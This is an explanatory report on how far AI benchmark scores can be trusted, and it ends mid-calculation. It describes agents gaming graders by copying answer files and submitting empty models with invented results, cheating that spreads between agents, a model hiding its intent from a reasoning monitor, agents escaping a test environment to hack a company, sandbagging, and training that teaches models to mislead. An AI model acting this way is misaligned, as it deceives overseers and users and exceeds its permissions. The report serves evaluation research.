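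GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case. Its first three figures are almost identical, so it answers nearly all the questions correctly every time and fails the same 2% or so every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, by contrast, often gets a question right on one try and wrong on the next. Kelly and colleagues describe both as gaps in reliability, and stress that the top models solve at least one of the sixteen in essentially every family. But a model can do that and still fail one of the four questions on every try. On average, such questions account for about half of the shortfall.

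Visual perception errors, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers. Since 58% of the questions included a picture, the models went wrong at least about twice as often on those as on text-only questions. Reasoning at high effort instead of low raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score for all sixteen answers by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks.

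Harder visual tests show a much larger gap between models and people. *An Exam for Active Observers*, a test from July 2026, includes tasks such as counting connected regions. The best of six leading models solved 9 of its 85 items (about 11%), while three people averaged 96.1%. Newer versions of those models have since come out, and some do well on the easy pictures in *Humanity's First Exam*.

The researchers kept a question only if at least one model from an earlier group had got it wrong, so the 86% does not estimate how often models fail at everyday questions. They also kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original question, yet people got only 90.8% of those questions right on a single try. A person who had to answer sixteen times might also make a mistake, but nobody tested this.

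Across 19 kinds of task, models tended to be least accurate on those where people were most accurate (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well on counting objects, where models were weak. This supports the premise of Mancoridis and colleagues that models fail in different ways from people. An employer can reasonably assume that a person who writes difficult proofs can also count the mugs in a photograph, but can't safely assume the same of a model.

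How much this matters depends on whether someone can check the answers. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can ask a model for sixteen attempts and keep one that passes, so the model only has to succeed once. A shop that uses a model to count stock from photographs, with nobody checking the results, needs every count to be right. If the model always miscounts partly hidden boxes, the shop won't discover the error by running the count again.

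## Agents that satisfy the grader without doing the task

A model that takes a multiple-choice test can affect its score only through its answers. An agent can also open files, run programs and sometimes search the web, so it may be able to engage in reward hacking by finding the answers or changing how the grader marks its work.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes two cases. In one, agents had to list the ID numbers of certain entries in a large log file, which takes about eight steps to do honestly. OpenAI's o3 found the grader's file of precomputed answers in the task folder and copied them in two steps. In the other, agents had to prepare data, train a small model and report how well it performed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions and worked out that the program never opened the trained model. It then submitted an empty model file and invented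 results, which passed the automated checks.

A more thorough grader would have caught the empty file, but no grader that checks only the answers could have caught o3's copying, because the answers were correct. Testers also need a record of what the agent did, or a way to keep the agent from accessing the answers.

### How training on scores can strengthen an exploit

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader gives an exploit full marks, training makes the exploit more likely too.

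Take some invented numbers. A model tries an exploit in 5% of its attempts at a hard task, and the exploit always works. Its honest attempts succeed 20% of the time. The exploit's share of all successful attempts is then

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 0.21

If the developer trains the model to imitate its successful attempts, it will use the exploit about 21% of the time. A second round raises this to 57% and a third to 87%, assuming the model's honest attempts don't improve. If honest attempts had succeeded 90% of the time, the exploit's share would still be under 7% after three rounds. Training therefore strengthens exploits most on tasks that the model can't yet do honestly.

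Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mostly from examples, used exploits in 0.6% of runs, while R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9%. The models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the difference. Some models that almost never used exploits on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

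Penalizing cheating during training can backfire. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an experiment in which developers used a monitor to read a model's reasoning and penalize signs of cheating. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning.

### Correcting a score for cheated passes

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, measured how much cheating can add to a score. The researchers tested 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a benchmark built from past hacking contests. In each task, an agent has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and recover a hidden string called a flag. The agents could search the web, where solutions to old contests are often available. Each model tried each task once under each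 of three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. The researchers audited every run but excluded 23 from the analysis because one model had mostly stopped without doing anything.

They counted a run as cheating if the agent looked online for the solution or searched its own test environment for the flag. Reading about a general hacking technique didn't count. A language model read every run, a program searched for signs the model had missed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

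With no instructions about cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 attempts, or 41.5%. Cheating was involved in 78 of those passes (37.1%). Without them, the score is

41.5% × (1 − 0.371) = 26.1%

All but one of the models cheated at least once. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 tasks, but GPT-5.5 passed 15 of them without cheating, while Claude Opus 4.8 passed only 8 without cheating.

The corrected figure of 26.1% probably underestimates the models' ability, because it counts every cheated pass as a failure, and a model may look up an answer that it could have worked out. When told to solve the tasks legitimately and not to search for solutions, the models solved 36.0% without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 honest solutions to 20, far more than the four-task difference that the researchers attribute to chance. The corrected figure measures how often the models solved tasks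 honestly without being told to.

"Cheating" is also a harsh word for some of these runs. The original instructions didn't forbid web searches, and a search that named the contest counted as cheating even if it found nothing useful. A company testing a known security hole might be glad to have an agent look up the published method. But passing this way is poor evidence that the agent could break into a system nobody has written about.

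The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines cheating more narrowly, as going outside the scope of the task or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute treats its cheating rates as minimums because its automated monitor may miss cases. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

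### Telling agents not to cheat

Instructions not to cheat greatly reduced cheating in Dreadnode's study. Models attempted to cheat in 33.0% of runs without such instructions and in 18.6% when told to solve the tasks legitimately. The rate fell to 8.5% with a stricter prompt that listed the forbidden actions and warned of monitoring and automatic failure. The number of runs that passed by cheating fell from 78 to 30 to 11 across the three conditions.

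The instructions reduced web cheating but not searches for the flag in the test environment. Between the original and strictest prompts, the number of runs with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, while the number with these environment searches rose from 15 to 20. Seven models began searching the environment this way for the first time, so the prompt may have redirected some cheating.

A similar warning had much less effect in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026). Seven agents had to improve a program that made predictions from tables of data. They could check its score on a public test set but never saw a second, hidden set. The researchers had planted a way to raise the public score that would not work on the hidden data.

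One task can be pictured as predicting how much customers spend. The amount follows the formula

y = βᵀx + b + noise

where x is a list of 50 measurements, β is a set of weights that the agent can learn, and b is an amount specific to each customer and unrelated to the measurements. The same customers appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can estimate b from a customer's earlier records. The hidden set contains only new customers, for whom that method is useless. In another task, the training data contained near-copies of the public test cases. In the last, the labels were random coin flips, so no honest method could do better than chance.

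Language models judged 57.1% of the runs to be reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated customers, 72.5% on the one with near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips. Half the runs included a warning against relying on such leaks, which reduced the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of that reduction came from one model, GPT-5.4.

Using a customer's past records is sometimes correct, as when a shop wants to predict what its existing customers will spend next month. In the runs without a warning, nobody told the agents that their program had to work for new customers, so those runs are weak evidence of cheating. The runs with the warning are better evidence, and more than half of them still relied on a leak. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in their reasoning in at least 88% of their hacked runs.

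### Perfect scores without solving a task

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the highest score that cheating alone could achieve. They built BenchJack, an automated auditor that studies how a benchmark grades its tasks, checks for eight kinds of flaw, and constructs an exploit. The exploit must go through the official test procedure and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

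BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks. On nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, its exploits got near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. The most damaging flaws tended to affect every task at once. In SWE-bench, for example, the tests run in the same environment as the agent's changes, so a submission can alter the test results.

A coding agent then repaired the benchmarks. The repairs stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones. A round of repairs cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks, which had kept the agent and the grader better separated before the repairs. After up to three rounds, under 10% of the tasks on those four were hackable, and two of them had no hackable tasks. Some of the other benchmarks would need a new design, because the agent and the grader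 share an environment.

BenchJack was built to cheat, so its results don't show that models with high scores got them by cheating. Only a record of the runs could show whether a model that scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified had used an exploit. In one real case that Wang and colleagues mention, IQuest-Coder-V1 found about a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench by copying human repairs from the projects' histories. Its reported score was 81.4%, but without those answers it would have been about 61%.

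### A grader that agents cannot reach

Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) designed *OWE-Bench* to keep agents away from the grader. It has 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or making a database faster. Agents have a time limit of 4 to 18 hours, depending on the task, and usually have some example cases to test their work on. The benchmark then freezes the submission and passes it to a separate grader with no internet connection, which uses its own clean copy of the checking code to test the work on hidden cases. Before accepting a task, the researchers gave agents the grader's code and told them to get the highest score they could without doing the engineering.

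Fourteen models then tried each task eight times, a total of 2,912 runs. Models tried to cheat in only 38 runs (1.3%), and tampering with the grader never raised a score. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol tried to guess the random numbers behind some hidden cases but failed. Eight attempts that exploited the task itself earned some credit. The researchers changed those scores to zero, which lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points.

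Testing on hidden cases made a much larger difference. Submissions scored 18 points higher on average on the example cases than on the hidden ones. Gemini 4 Argon would have ranked fifth instead of eighth if Cole and colleagues had graded the models on the examples. They didn't count this gap as cheating, since an engineer can honestly build something that works only in the conditions tested. But some of the submissions that contributed to the gap relied on quirks of the practice data, and Prasad and colleagues might have called that reward hacking.

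### Separating the test from the model

| Study | What the agents could reach | Models | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Public test data with a planted leak | 7 | 57.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | The live web and files in the test environment | 22 | 33.0% without instructions |
| Thaman | Task files, including some of the grader's, but no web | 13 | 0% to 13.9%, depending on the model |
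| Cole and colleagues | Example cases and a saved copy of the web, with a separate grader | 14 | 1.3% |

The studies used different models, tasks and definitions, so the gap between 57.1% and 1.3% doesn't show how much a separate grader helps. Comparisons within one study are more informative. Thaman ran the same kinds of task with tighter controls, such as removing the folder that contained the answers o3 had copied. The exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies that it went from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The rate of honest success didn't fall, so most of the cheating on these tasks depended on how the test was built.

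How often an agent hacks the reward also depends on the model. On the same BAITBENCH tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 hacked the reward in 76.1% of its runs and Kimi K2.5 in 20.8%. Kimi's rate is low partly because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it logged experiments, its rate was 46.8%, still well below Claude's.

The effect of cheating on a score depends on how often agents try it and how often it works:

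share of runs that earn credit after cheating = share with an attempt × share of attempts that earn credit

In Dreadnode's runs without instructions, agents tried to cheat in 167 of 506 runs (33.0%) and passed in 78 of those 167 (46.7%), so they both tried to cheat and passed in 15.4% of all runs. The corresponding figures for OWE-Bench are 1.3%, 21% and about 0.3%. How often agents try to cheat depends largely on the model, its instructions and how easy the exploit is to find, while how often an attempt succeeds depends mostly on the test.

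A buyer can therefore trust a score from a well-isolated benchmark even if the model is inclined to cheat. But the score doesn't show that the model will behave honestly in the buyer's office, where checks may be much weaker.

### Cheating rates by model

The security startup Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates on December 1, 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and averages each model's results over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The rates included 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, also lists Gray Swan's rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

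The seven best-ranked models were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. But rates for Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, so you can't reliably predict how a model behaves from who developed it. Rates can also differ between versions and tests. Forkast reports that the testing organization METR had detected more cheating in OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated.

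Gray Swan's definition of reward hacking covers more than fooling a grader. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. An employer would want to know about this, but it is closer to carelessness than to cheating. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so outsiders can't easily check which behaviors it counted as reward hacking.

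Cheating can also do damage outside the test. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most of these studies test one agent at a time, but companies increasingly use agents in teams. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to find out whether they copy one another's cheating. Each programming problem had a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the faulty test, or disobey the instructions and cheat to pass it.

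Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced this first-round cheating to a sentence in the team instructions, rather than to working in a team. The sentence said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

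Seeing a successful cheat had a larger effect. When the team's shared record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other models also cheated more after a single accepted cheat, with GPT-4.1's rate rising from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%.

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. This is probably because a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass. Agents also seem to treat acceptance as permission. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

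Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six others. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the agents moved on to a second problem, all of them followed the rule. But in a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one.

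Warnings from honest agents were more effective. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 with one warning about the faulty test and to 2 with two warnings. But a warning had much less effect once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated.

Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. A benchmark that scored these problems only by whether the tests passed would have ranked it below the models that cheated. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro contained faulty tests of this kind by accident, so an honest agent could lose points there too. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating starts in ordinary work. They do suggest that an agent that rarely cheats when tested alone may cheat more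 often in a team.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic investigated a case on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Its model recognized the benchmark and found the encrypted answers, a form of cheating that Prasad and colleagues also mention. Users' research questions don't come with an answer key, so a score obtained this way is weak evidence of how well the model would research them.

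Recognizing a test can also make a model look more honest than it is. Dreadnode's strictest prompt told agents that someone was monitoring the test, while the milder one only told them not to cheat. Part of the drop in cheating from 18.6% to 8.5% may therefore come from the threat of being caught, although the strictest prompt also listed the forbidden actions in more detail.

A model can also do badly on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. If a model could complete 80% of a set of dangerous tasks but deliberately failed half of those, it would score 40%, and removing cheated passes would not correct the error. The safety lab Apollo Research tests models for this. Forkast reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the evaluators were looking for in one of Apollo's tests, it was completely wrong about 70% of the time. A model that guesses wrong may choose a strategy that doesn't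 serve its purpose, so its score can be misleading in a direction that neither it nor the testers intended.

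## Scores that reward confidence, style and selective reporting

A model can also score higher by guessing when it doesn't know the answer, or by writing in a style that judges like. A developer can report a higher score by trying many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. All of this can happen even when the test has fresh questions and a secure grader.

### Guessing when unsure

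Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that under this rule declining to answer is never the best choice. Suppose a model is 20% sure of an answer. If it guesses, its expected score is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

and if it declines, it gets 0. Now take two models that both know 60 of the 100 answers on a test and are 20% sure of each of the other 40. One declines those 40 and scores 60%. The other guesses, and on average it scores 68% and makes 32 false statements. The guesser ranks higher, although the two models know exactly the same things.

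A penalty for wrong answers changes the best choice. Kalai and colleagues propose picking a confidence level *t* and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. A model whose chance of being right is *p* then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.5, the penalty is one point, and the model that is 20% sure expects 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so it should decline. If t is 0.9, the penalty is nine points. Even a penalty of a quarter of a point makes a 20% guess worth nothing on average. Some exams for people have used such penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

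The proposal also requires testers to state *t* in the instructions, because the confidence needed to justify an answer depends on it. It would apply the rule to the main benchmarks instead of adding another test of honesty. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave credit only for correct answers. On the tenth, which a language model graded against a list of criteria, "I don't know" could score lower than an answer with invented facts.

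"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models go on inventing facts because developers optimize for benchmark scores that reward guessing. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from its initial training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline, but declining would lower its benchmark scores. This argument establishes that benchmarks create an incentive to guess, but not that the incentive is the main reason models guess.

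Experiments show that rewards affect guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model also states how confident it is in its answer. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus a Brier score, which is the squared difference between that result and the stated confidence. A model with a 20% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 if it states 100% confidence, and 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04 if it states 20%. The method improved both accuracy and the match between confidence and results.

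### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how it works. A model gets no tools, and the instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident because declining is better than being wrong. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, and "28.0" is wrong. The firm then calculates

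guessing rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

which it calls the hallucination rate. Its overall score for the benchmark is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

In fall 2026, the guessing rates of leading models ranged from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis measured 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

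The rate leaves out the questions a model got right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. Claude Opus 5.5's overall score of 48 implies that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. It therefore gave more correct answers than Carbon, but more than three times as many wrong ones.

Which model is better depends on how serious a mistake is. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compares that model with GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the benchmark. The first two rows below are the published results, and the third is calculated from them.

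| Points lost per wrong answer | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | 50 |
| 1 | 43 | 42 |
| 3 | about 6 | about 28 |

GPT-6 Astra is well ahead if mistakes carry no penalty, but far behind if a mistake counts three times as much as a correct answer. The third row assumes that both models would have answered the same questions under a heavier penalty, though they might have declined more often if told about it.

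Argon's guessing rate was 15% on that earlier version and 4% on the October one, for which the firm had removed, revised and added questions. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed. A guessing rate therefore depends on the questions as well as the model, and small differences between models may not hold on other sets of questions.

Guessing now affects a prominent ranking, the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026). In the version introduced in October, accuracy on these questions counts for 10% of the total and not guessing for 5%. Carbon took first place with 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5. Carbon's lower guessing rate was worth about two points, so Claude Opus 5.5 would probably have led if the index had ignored guessing.

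Scoring can also reward models too much for declining to answer. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have placed fourth of 36 on the original benchmark in 2025. Under the new weights it would score 5 out of 15 points, the same as a model that got half the questions right and half wrong. No model came close to this in 2025, and the one that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

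### Votes between two answers

Many requests, such as one for a wedding toast, have no answer key. Chatbot Arena, a public website that began in 2023, ranks models on such requests by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or declares a tie.

A plain count of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks sports teams. It gives each model a rating R and chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes. On the usual scale, the chance that A beats B is

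P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%. The method can rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as other opponents connect them. It assumes that if model A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C.

The rating reflects voters' preferences, which don't depend only on correctness. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Earlier experiments found that people also approve flawed answers that are long or flattering. Headings, bold type and bullet points can also win votes by making an answer look thorough at a glance.

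Statisticians can correct for length by adding it to the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against B, but its answers are twice as long. If the votes as a whole show that doubling an answer's length would by itself win 58% of the time, then A's odds of winning fall from 1.5 to

1.5 / (0.58/0.42) ≈ 1.09

which is a win rate of about 52%. The same method works for headings or lists.

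These corrections can remove too much or too little. Some answers are longer because they contain more useful information, and a length correction takes away part of the credit for it. A correction also misses any feature that no one has measured, and unjustified confidence is much harder to measure than length.

### Training on approval

Developers also use human judgments to train models. They collect people's ratings of answers, build a second model that predicts those ratings, and train the language model to get high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes answers better or only more convincing.

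In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People had three minutes to judge each reading answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and they earned more for correct judgments. They judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

| Task | Source of the training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
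|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Ratings from people with no time limit | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | The two easiest tests of each program | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, people misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the training, and slightly more time on the programs, so they hadn't become careless.

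Training had made the models better at defending wrong answers. One supported a false claim about academic publishing with invented quotations full of statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The models also wrote programs that were harder to read, so people checked them with only a few quick tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the fault lay mainly in what they had rewarded before.

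The results show that approval can diverge from correctness under ordinary training methods. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters, so the results don't show how often a leading model of 2026 misleads people. The risk of being misled is greatest when a judge can't check the answer in the time available, and Wen and colleagues note that voters on public leaderboards may spend only about a minute.

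### Models as judges

Because human votes are slow and expensive, many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that a "null model" that gives the same response to every prompt can get high scores from such judges. It won 86.5% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, even though that benchmark corrects for length, and got top-ranked scores on two other benchmarks with model judges.

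Like BenchJack's exploits, the null model was a deliberate attack, so it is little evidence about ordinary high scorers. But a judge that rates an irrelevant text above real answers is scoring something other than their quality, and correcting for length doesn't fix that.

Some newer benchmarks limit what the judge decides. For AA-Omniscience, the judge compares each short answer with a reference answer, and Jackson and colleagues chose as judge the model whose marks agreed best with human grading. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes other safeguards. In a test of questions about long documents, an answer has to meet every item on a checklist. A coding test uses both a judge and automatic tests, and a program that fails any essential check scores zero. A fixed, irrelevant response should fail all three tests, although a judge can still misgrade individual answers.

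Some scores still include presentation by design. AA-Briefcase, a test of professional work, combines success on a checklist with ratings of analysis and presentation. In September 2026 Gemini 4 Argon met 65% of the checklist items, the highest share the firm had recorded, but a low presentation rating of 1308 lowered its overall score. A month later Gemini 4 Carbon scored 126 points higher overall, with ratings 120 points higher for analysis and 293 points higher for presentation.

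A consulting firm that sends documents straight to clients has good reason to count that improvement, but a firm whose staff rewrite every document should look at the checklist results instead. It can do that only if the testers publish them separately.

### When a preference score is valid

Preference votes are a valid measure of users' satisfaction. If a company wants to know which model's wedding toasts people like best, a blind vote between two toasts is close to the ideal test. The same is true of AA-3D, in which people rate interactive 3D scenes that models have built. Voters can see whether a scene is attractive and works smoothly, and no hidden fact would show them to be wrong.

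Votes are weaker evidence about medical advice or tax law, where a reader may be satisfied with a false answer. They can still be useful if the voters are experts with enough time to check the answers.

Even as a measure of satisfaction, votes are reliable only if the voters resemble the people who will use the product and the model they voted on is the one customers get. Visitors to a free website may enjoy a chatty style that office workers find tiresome after repeated use. A vote after one exchange also can't show whether people will still be satisfied when they act on the advice.

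### The best of 27 versions

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that Chatbot Arena let some developers test many unreleased models and publish only the result they liked best. They analysed two million votes and other records covering 243 models. By their count, Meta tested 27 private models and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta launched Llama 4. They found none from academic laboratories. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

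Publishing the best of many results raises a score even if all the versions are equally good, because each measured rating contains some luck. If the luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best result is expected to exceed the true rating by about

- 0.56σ for 2 versions
- 1.54σ for 10 versions
- 2.0σ for 27 versions

Singh and colleagues checked this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. That corresponds to winning 53% of votes instead of 50%, which few users would notice, but it could move a model up several places.

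Real versions also differ in quality. Suppose the true ratings of the 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 11²), or about 23, and the highest-rated version would be expected to score about 46 points above the average. Roughly 35 of those points reflect a real advantage with voters, and 11 are luck. New votes after the launch would gradually shrink its lead to about 35 points.

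The paper also includes a simulation but describes the results inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The calculation above is probably a better guide to the effect of luck alone.

The Arena's operators rejected the charge of unfairness, replying that developers decide how many versions to test and that the leaderboard lists only the model a developer releases. The selection effect remains, since a developer can look at the private ratings before deciding what to release. Singh and colleagues recommended setting a public limit on private tests and permanently publishing every result.

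The version of Llama 4 Maverick that took second place in April 2025 was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and Meta released a different version to the public. The operators said that Meta should have made this clearer. When they added the public version, it ranked 32nd. Luck of the size measured above is unlikely to explain a fall of 30 places, so most of the fall probably came from the difference between the two versions.

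Frequent testing also lets a developer collect more of the visitors' prompts, because its models can appear in more votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received about 30%. The researchers also trained a small model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test of similar prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. Part of a high rating may therefore reflect training on the kinds of prompts that Arena visitors write.

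### Launch figures from different harnesses

A developer can also choose how to run a benchmark and which rival scores to print beside its own. In the first days of September 2026, four companies launched models and published these scores on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark:

- 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3
- 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra
- 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash
- 67.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1

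The four launch scores are not a reliable ranking because, as Marie (2026) points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, the companies did not run the models under the same conditions. Harnesses can differ even in how long they let a model work and in what happens when a run crashes. The makers of one harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model, which is more than the 8-point gap between the highest and lowest launch scores.

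Marie also compared the scores that different companies gave for the same rival models:

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

The models were the same, so the differences must come mostly from the test conditions, the scoring or the version of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench in both tables, but taking one model's score from Meta and the other's from Anthropic could make either model look far ahead.

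Companies often copy rivals' scores from earlier announcements or public leaderboards. Marie sees nothing wrong with this if they name the source and the conditions match. Copying can even be fairer than running a rival's model in an unfamiliar harness. But a company may spend weeks tuning the setup for its own new model and then compare the result with an old score that a rival's model got at a lower effort setting.

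An independent test that month ranked the models differently. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 led an index of coding tests with 70 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 67 and Muse Spark 1.3 with about the same. The index measures different things from DeepSWE, and each model ran in its own maker's coding program, so the results don't refute the DeepSWE figures. Buyers who plan to use those programs can learn a lot from the index, but those with an in-house harness would have to run the models there.

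## What happens when models reach the top of a benchmark

As models improve, the best scores on a fixed set of tasks bunch together near the top until the benchmark is saturated, meaning it can no longer reliably rank the best models. When this happens depends on both the scores and the number of items.

### Why 95% may not beat 94%

If a benchmark's items are independent draws from one population of tasks, the standard error of a score *s* on *n* items is

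√(s(1 − s)/n)

Suppose two models score 94% and 95% on 500 items, so one solved 470 and the other 475. Their standard errors are 1.06 and 0.97 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference is

√(1.06² + 0.97²) ≈ 1.44 points

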